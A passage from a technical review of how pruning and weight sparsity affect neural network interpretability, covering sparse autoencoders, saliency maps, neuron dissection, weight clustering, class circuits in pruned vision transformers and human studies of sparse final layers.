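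Averaged over all methods and scores, the SAEs degraded most in the middle layers, where the energy was lowest, so energy doesn't predict which layers are most affected either. Gupte and colleagues think that disturbances from earlier layers build up. They therefore tried pruning early layers less and later layers more, while keeping the average amount of pruning the same. This reduced perplexity from 212 to 148 with Wanda and from 141 to 98 with SparseGPT, but they didn't report SAE scores for the new schedule.

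Those perplexities are a reason to be cautious about the main result. A perplexity of 212 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 212 tokens, which is very poor for a model of this size. The prediction scores appear to compare the pruned model with and without the SAE, so they could stay near 1 even if the pruned model no longer behaves like the dense one.

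### A changed explanation or a changed model?

When pruning changes an explanation, the network may have begun to use different information, or the method of explanation may have failed. A gradient map can also change a lot when the predictions barely do. Suppose a network computes

$$f(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x)$$

Pruning the second term changes the output by at most 0.01, but it changes the slope from $1+10\cos(1000x)$, which ranges from −9 to 11, to a constant 1. Each slope correctly describes how its own network responds to a tiny change, but the slope after pruning is a better guide to the effect of a large one.

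Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019) used this effect deliberately in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*. For each image, they removed the neurons that contributed least to the prediction. In one ImageNet classifier, they removed about 70% of the neurons, which changed the output by about 15% on average. Gradient maps from the pruned network were better at identifying important pixels than maps from the full network, but very heavy pruning made them worse again. This fits the improvement that Suwal and colleagues saw with light pruning, although they removed the same weights for every image and then retrained the network.

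Researchers should first check whether the explanation method depends on the model at all. Khakzar and colleagues describe a test that replaces the network's weights with random ones, layer by layer. If the saliency map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the network learned. Guided backpropagation, a popular method, fails this test because it largely redraws the edges in the image. Such a map might stay the same after pruning and still be worthless as an explanation.

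A researcher can delete each map's top pixels in turn and run both networks on the results to test whether pruning changed what the network relies on or only made its map worse. If deleting the dense map's pixels lowers the dense network's confidence by 60 points and the pruned network's by 20, and deleting the pruned map's pixels lowers them by 20 and 60, the networks rely on different parts of the image and both maps are reasonable. If the dense map's pixels lower both networks' confidence by 60 points and the pruned map's pixels lower both by 20, the networks still rely on the same parts and the pruned map is poor. Deleting random pixels gives a baseline, and a dense network with the same extra training would show how much of the change comes from finetuning.

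The published tests cover only part of this comparison. Suwal and colleagues measured how much accuracy fell when they deleted the pixels a map marked, but they did not swap maps between networks. Park and colleagues removed the marked pixels from the training images and trained a separate classifier on what was left. Retraining avoids testing a network on a kind of image it has never seen, but it shows whether the pixels are useful for the task in general, not whether the pruned network used them. Measuring a map's overlap with the outline of an object has a similar weakness, because a network that recognises boats by the water around them should have a map that marks the water, and that map would score poorly.

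The equivalent test for an SAE is to train a new one on the pruned model and compare its features with those of the old one. If the new SAE finds the same features in slightly different directions, the old SAE was only out of date. If many features are missing, and the two sets of features differ more than those of two SAEs trained on the dense model, the model itself has probably changed. Gupte and colleagues leave this experiment to future work.

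## Is a pruned network easier to understand?

A pruned network may be no easier to understand than the original, even if it still behaves like it. Most studies of this question score networks automatically, for instance by counting the neurons that respond to a recognisable concept or the nodes involved in one decision. In a few studies, people try to predict what a network will do.

### Single neurons in pruned image classifiers

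Pruning might make individual neurons easier to understand by removing clutter, make them harder to understand by forcing a smaller network to pack more into each one, or make no difference. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) tested these possibilities on ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet.

They used network dissection, which compares each unit (a convolutional channel) with pictures that have a label for every pixel, such as a colour, a texture or an object. The method marks the places where the unit's activation is in its top 0.5% and calculates

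$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\text{pixels both marked and labelled}}{\text{pixels marked, labelled or both}}$$

A unit counts as interpretable if its overlap with some concept exceeds 0.05. Suppose a unit marks 200 pixels, the label "dog" covers 1,000, and 100 pixels are in both. The overlap is the 100 shared pixels divided by the 1,100 pixels in either region, or 0.09, so the unit counts as a dog detector even though it misses 900 of the dog's 1,000 pixels.

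Frankle and Bau repeatedly removed a fifth of a network's remaining weights, reset the others to their values from early in training, and retrained the network. The number of interpretable units barely changed until accuracy began to fall, when less than about 17% of the weights remained. Up to that point, pruning made the network neither easier nor harder to understand by this measure.

The individual units were less stable than the totals. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still matched the same concept. Only about 56% of the originally interpretable units therefore kept their meaning, and notes made on the dense network would be wrong for the rest. Frankle and Bau point out that removing whole channels instead of single weights might give a different result.

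*Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (von Rad and Seuffert, 2024) reached a similar conclusion with another image classifier, GoogLeNet. It used a score that estimates how easily an observer could tell which new images will activate a unit after seeing images that activate it strongly or weakly. The score had almost no correlation with the amount of pruning (0.092). But networks with an accuracy of 0.1%, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes, also got high scores. A unit that responds to red is easy to predict even in a network that can't classify anything, so the score is weak evidence of whether the network's decisions are understandable.

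*Concept-Monitor* (2023) found interpretable neurons in a pruned network whose remaining weights still had their random initial values. The mask, which sets which weights are removed, came from a trained network, so it may carry some of what that network learned in training. *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?* (2025) mentions more encouraging earlier work that found "sweet spots", levels of pruning at which both performance and perceived explainability improved.

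### Do pruned weights form clusters?

A network might also become easier to read if its nodes fell into groups with few connections between them, because a reader could then study one group at a time. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, measured this with the normalised cut, or n-cut. A program divides the nodes into $k$ groups $X_1,\dots,X_k$ and adds up the share of each group's edge weight that leaves the group:

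$$\text{n-cut}=\sum_{i=1}^k\frac{W(X_i,\bar X_i)}{\operatorname{vol}(X_i)}$$

$W(X_i,\bar X_i)$ is the total absolute weight of the edges between group $i$ and the rest of the network. The volume $\operatorname{vol}(X_i)$ is the sum of the edge weights at every node in the group, so edges inside the group count twice. Suppose two groups each have internal edges with a total weight of 9, and the edges between the groups have a total weight of 2. Each volume is 20, and the n-cut is 2/20 + 2/20, or 0.2. With 12 equal groups and randomly placed edges, about 11/12 of each group's volume would come from edges to other groups, so the n-cut would be about 11. Untrained MLPs scored 10.2 to 10.4.

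Any graph with many zeros is easier to split, so Filan and colleagues also compared each network with 50 copies whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. Pruning MLPs to 90% sparsity lowered the n-cut, and the pruned networks were often easier to split than all 50 copies, particularly when trained with dropout, which switches off random nodes during training. In small convolutional networks, pruning gave no advantage over the shuffled copies. In *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), every pruned network trained on pictures of clothes was easier to split than all 320 of its shuffled copies, but only one in ten of those trained on the more varied photographs of CIFAR-10 was.

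The n-cut uses only the weights, so it doesn't show whether the groups do different jobs. Filan and colleagues tested for this indirectly by training MLPs on two digits side by side. In one version the network had to add the digits, which encourages it to process each half separately, and in the other both halves showed the same digit. Relative to their shuffled copies, the adding networks split more cleanly than the same-digit networks, but their n-cuts themselves were no lower.

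### The same models compared at five levels

Zhang's *Sparse but Not Simpler* directly tests whether more modular weights come with simpler decisions. It uses two vision transformers, DeiT-III and DeiT-B, which divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. Zhang pruned them to 70% and 90% sparsity, mostly with Wanda, then finetuned them for two passes through ImageNet, using either the correct labels or distillation from the dense model.

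A third kind of model, a dense one given the same finetuning on labels but no pruning, served as a control. Finetuning alone lowered DeiT-III's accuracy from 83.7% to 81.6% and raised its average confidence from 0.78 to 0.89. With both finetuning and pruning, accuracy was 80.4% at 70% sparsity and 61.5% at 90%.

The table compares the versions of DeiT-III finetuned on labels. "Class separation" measures how well a neuron's or SAE feature's activation separates images of one class from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. "Spread" is the entropy of a neuron's activation over the 1,000 classes.

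| Measure | Simpler if | Dense | Finetuned dense | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights: modularity gap | higher | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Neurons: class separation | higher | 0.853 | 0.773 | 0.791 | 0.774 |
| Neurons: spread over classes | lower | 3.23 | 3.40 | 3.39 | 3.80 |
| SAE features: class separation | higher | 0.687 | 0.673 | 0.661 | – |
| Circuits: share of nodes | lower | 15.0% | about 15.2% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
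| Attribution maps: gain over random | higher | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

The modularity gap is the average n-cut of shuffled copies minus the n-cut of the real weights, so a larger gap means clearer clusters. The gap doubled at 70% sparsity and nearly quadrupled at 90%. Most of the increase comes from which weights pruning removed. When Zhang shuffled the surviving weights only among the surviving positions, the gap at 70% sparsity was 0.33 instead of 0.54.

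Finetuning alone lowered the neurons' class separation from 0.853 in the dense model to 0.773. Class separation was 0.791 in the 70% pruned model, so pruning seems to have slightly offset the drop from finetuning. Without the finetuning-only control, the lower score in the pruned model would look like damage from pruning. In DeiT-B, pruning made class separation slightly worse. On most of the neuron, SAE and attribution measures, finetuning had at least as large an effect as pruning to 70%.

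Pruning could also make the attribution maps look better than they are. Zhang deleted pixels in the order a map ranked them and averaged the model's confidence over the deletions. A lower average normally means a better map, and it fell from 0.216 in the dense model to 0.084 in the 90% pruned one. But the pruned model loses confidence whichever pixels are missing. Deleting pixels in random order gave 0.394 in the dense model and 0.093 in the pruned one, so the maps' advantage over a random order almost disappeared.

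### Making class circuits comparable

A class circuit is a set of nodes that reproduces the model's decision about one class, such as whether an image shows an alligator, when every other node takes its average value. Zhang defined 74,160 nodes per model, including every MLP neuron, the query, key and value of each attention head, and the separate numbers that pass between components. For each of 100 classes, training found a mask that kept as few nodes as possible while matching the model's own yes-or-no decisions.

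Because some models are easier to imitate than others, one circuit may be smaller only because it is less accurate. Zhang therefore compared circuits at matched fidelity, measured by Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the circuit and the model agree, and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. If a model labels 25 of 100 images "alligator" and its circuit labels none that way, they agree 75% of the time, but $p_e$ is also 75%, so kappa is zero. Correcting for chance matters most for the 90% pruned models, which often fail to recognise a class. For each class, Zhang took the lowest kappa that any model's circuit reached and removed the lowest-ranked nodes from the other circuits until they were as small as possible at that kappa. The dense model's alligator circuit had a kappa of 0.72 and the lowest for that class was 0.68, so the dense circuit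 shrank from 16.7% of the nodes to 15.8%.

The other safeguard is Zhang's LayerNorm clamp, which divides by the full model's scale or the circuit's own, whichever is larger, so that LayerNorm can't amplify the remaining nodes. The rule includes the circuit's own scale because average values can make some activations larger than they were in the full model. Dividing these by the full model's scale made the numbers overflow, and nine of the trained circuits lost all their nodes.

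### Fewer weights but no fewer nodes

The dense model's circuits contained 15.0% of the nodes on average, or about 11,100. The circuits of the four Wanda models were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger, or roughly 420 to 620 nodes, and the 95% intervals for all four differences were above zero. In a separate comparison, finetuning alone added 0.24 points and pruning to 70% added another 0.58. Magnitude pruning enlarged the circuits by 2.12 points, more than Wanda did.

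The pruned circuits had about 3 times fewer weights than the dense ones at 70% sparsity and about 9 times fewer at 90%, but removing the same proportion of weights at random would leave any fixed set of nodes with about 3.3 or 10 times fewer. As a share of the weights remaining in the model, the circuits grew slightly, from 22.8% in the dense model to 24.2% at 70% sparsity and 24.9% at 90%.

The circuits of different classes didn't become more separate either. Nodes that appeared in at least 90% of a model's class circuits made up 2.66% of all nodes in the dense model and about 3% in the pruned models.

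The evidence that circuits did not shrink is stronger than the evidence that they grew. The intervals account for differences between classes but not between repeated rounds of finetuning or circuit search. Pruned models are also more fragile. When a random 10% of nodes were set to their average values, the dense model kept 76% of its accuracy, the 70% pruned model kept 50%, and the 90% pruned model kept 2%. Replacing nodes with average values might therefore make the pruned models' circuits larger. When Zhang instead used activations from other images, circuits at 70% pruning were still larger than the dense model's, but at 90% the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

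Other choices in the search could greatly change the result. Without the clamp, the pruned circuits were slightly smaller than the dense ones, though again not reliably. When the search processed all images of the class before the others, the 90% circuits were 6.1 points larger than the dense ones, compared with 1.5 points when the images were shuffled. The absolute sizes also depend on the penalty. A dense circuit trained with twice the penalty reached the same kappa with about half as many nodes, but a person would still have thousands to read.

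### Restoring the weights that pruning removed

Comparing the circuits' sizes would mean little if the circuits didn't contain what each class depends on. To check this, Zhang pruned DeiT-III to 70% without finetuning, so that the whole drop in the log probability of the correct class came from the missing weights. For each class, Zhang then put back removed weights that connected two nodes of that class's dense circuit and measured how much of the drop this reversed.

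Restoring the circuit's weights, about 4% of those in the model's main layers, undid 93% of the total damage with Wanda and 81% with magnitude pruning. Restoring the same number of weights undid at most 42% when they came from other classes' circuits, connected random nodes, or lay outside the circuit but had similar pruning scores. Accuracy on alligators fell from 92% to 48% after pruning and returned to 92% when Zhang restored the alligator circuit.

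Restoring the weights raised the share of other images assigned to the restored class by only 0.1 percentage points, so the repair didn't come from the model simply predicting that class more often. Some weights chosen by gradients failed this check, raising the share by 60 points or more. The restoration test is therefore good evidence that the dense circuits contain weights their classes need. Zhang didn't run the same test on the pruned models' circuits.

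### Why sparse language models gave a different result

OpenAI's weight-sparse language models had circuits with about one-sixteenth as many edges as dense models. The two studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Gao and colleagues | Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| When weights become zero | During training | After training |
| Share of zeros | Up to 99.9% | 70% and 90% |
| Decision | Which of two tokens comes next in simple code | Whether a photograph shows a given class |
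| Main measure of size | Edges | Nodes |
| LayerNorm | Free to amplify | Clamped |

The evidence best isolates the effect of choosing to count edges or nodes. In Zhang's models, the same circuits look 3 to 9 times simpler by one count and no simpler by the other, so the choice of count probably explains some of the 16-fold gap. It doesn't explain the whole gap, because Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits in sparse language models on most tasks. However, Drori's main comparison let LayerNorm amplify, and Drori proposes repeating it with a more faithful search.

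It is hard to separate the effect of how sparse a network is from the effect of when it was made sparse. Zhang found no sign that circuits shrank between 70% and 90% sparsity, but accuracy had already fallen by about 20 points at 90%. Pruning this model to 99.9% would probably leave nothing worth explaining, whereas a model trained with most of its weights at zero can adapt to them. Zhang hypothesises that training with sparse weights can organise the computation around the few available connections, while pruning removes weights from a computation that a dense network has already organised.

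Interference weights could be part of the reason. An article in the online interpretability series Transformer Circuits Thread describes them as connections between features that are irrelevant or even harmful to the model's behaviour. They arise because many features share the residual stream, and they can be large even between features that are never active together. Wanda and magnitude pruning score single entries of the weight matrices, so they cannot directly find these connections. Leo Gao, in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, considers the absence of interference weights the main advantage of weight-sparse training.

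Sparse factors complicate the argument about timing, because Yan and colleagues added the zeros after training and still found circuits with fewer edges. Their method creates new units, while pruning keeps the old ones, so the choice of units may matter as much as the timing. Their weight-sparse GPT-2 had about 68% zeros, close to Zhang's 70%, but they compared its circuits only with the factored model's, so their results don't show whether training at that level of sparsity makes circuits smaller than a dense model's. Dense language models may also be a better starting point than people once assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of these models' ordinary MLP neurons were as sparse as circuits made of SAE features.

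These studies also can't isolate the effect of using language rather than images, because recognising an alligator in any photograph is much harder than choosing a closing quotation mark. Simpler circuits still seem possible for images. Zhang cites a study in which convolutional networks trained to have clustered weights had smaller class circuits, although the clusters were no more specialised for particular classes.

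Zhang suggests training DeiT with sparse weights from the start, which would test whether the timing of sparsity matters while keeping the architecture the same. The reverse experiment would be to prune an ordinary language model to 70% and look for circuits on Gao and colleagues' tasks, counting nodes and clamping LayerNorm. If those circuits were no smaller than the dense model's, the use of a vision model couldn't by itself explain Zhang's result.

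### Can people predict what the network will do?

Fewer nodes and cleaner clusters are useful only if they help someone understand the network. Zachary Lipton's essay *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) describes a stricter standard, simulatability, which requires that a person could work through the model's calculation in a reasonable time. By this standard, a compact neural network can be easier to understand than a linear model with thousands of inputs. The nine-edge circuit for closing strings would meet the standard, but a class circuit with thousands of nodes would not.

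*ASNets* (2019) describes networks that choose actions in planning problems, including one with 7,634 parameters that picks a route for a car that may get flat tyres. A sparsity penalty left such networks with so few parameters that, *ASNets* argues, a person could simulate them mentally.

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, tested people's predictions directly. They kept all but the last layer of an ImageNet classifier and retrained that layer with a mix of L1 and squared penalties. The original layer combined 2,048 features for each class, but a sparse one could use only about 20 to 30 with little loss of accuracy.

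In one study, online workers saw pictures of five features that the last layer used for a class, along with their weights, but not the name of the class. They then chose which of three images the model would consider the best example of that class. They were right 63.0% of the time when the layer was sparse and 35.6% when it was dense, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

The dense layer did so badly because no small set of features accounts for its decisions. Its accuracy fell from 74.0% to 58.5% with only the ten largest weights for each class, and to 55.2% without those ten. The sparse layer's accuracy fell from 72.2% to 69.8% with only its top ten features, and to 10.8% without them. A reader who has time to examine only five features therefore learns much more about the sparse layer. But the earlier layers were as dense as before, so the experiment doesn't show that people understood how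 the network computes those features.

This result also differs from Zhang's in how the zeros arose. The penalty determined which features remained while the layer was learning to use them, and the network needed only about 1% of the layer's original connections. The result shows that sparsity can help people understand image classifiers, at least in one layer.

### Finding and correcting mistakes

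Wong and colleagues also used sparse layers to look for faults in language models that detect toxic comments. An earlier model had treated words for religions and nationalities as signs of toxicity, and other researchers had retrained it to remove this bias. In the sparse version of the retrained model, these terms made up 43% of the words associated with features for *non-toxic* comments, which suggests that the retraining reversed the bias instead of removing it.

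In a test, adding the word "christianity" to toxic comments changed the sparse model's answer to non-toxic 74.4% of the time. The same edit fooled the original dense model 62.2% of the time, although inspecting its last layer hadn't made the problem obvious. The sparse model therefore led to a correct prediction about the dense model, which is stronger evidence of understanding than a small number of connections.

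On ImageNet, setting a single feature to zero corrected more than 30% of the sparse model's mistakes. Workers could often see what had confused the model. When shown misclassified images without being told the correct or predicted class, they judged that the top feature for the predicted class matched the image 71% of the time, compared with 17% for a random feature.

People who can predict a model's output may still be unable to correct its mistakes. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes an experiment in which people worked with several models that estimated house prices. The researchers measured how well participants could predict each model's output, but participants couldn't correct any model's mistakes.

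A user might also want to change one behaviour without disturbing others. Yan and colleagues tried this in GPT-2 on a single example, the prompt "The opposite of up is". They used one unit from their sparse factors to edit the original dense weights, which raised the score of "down" relative to "left" by 0.216 and barely changed the predictions on seven unrelated prompts. For the same gain, this edit had fewer side effects than an edit with a random unit or a small trained adapter, but an edit that used the model's own dense activation on the prompt was more precise still.
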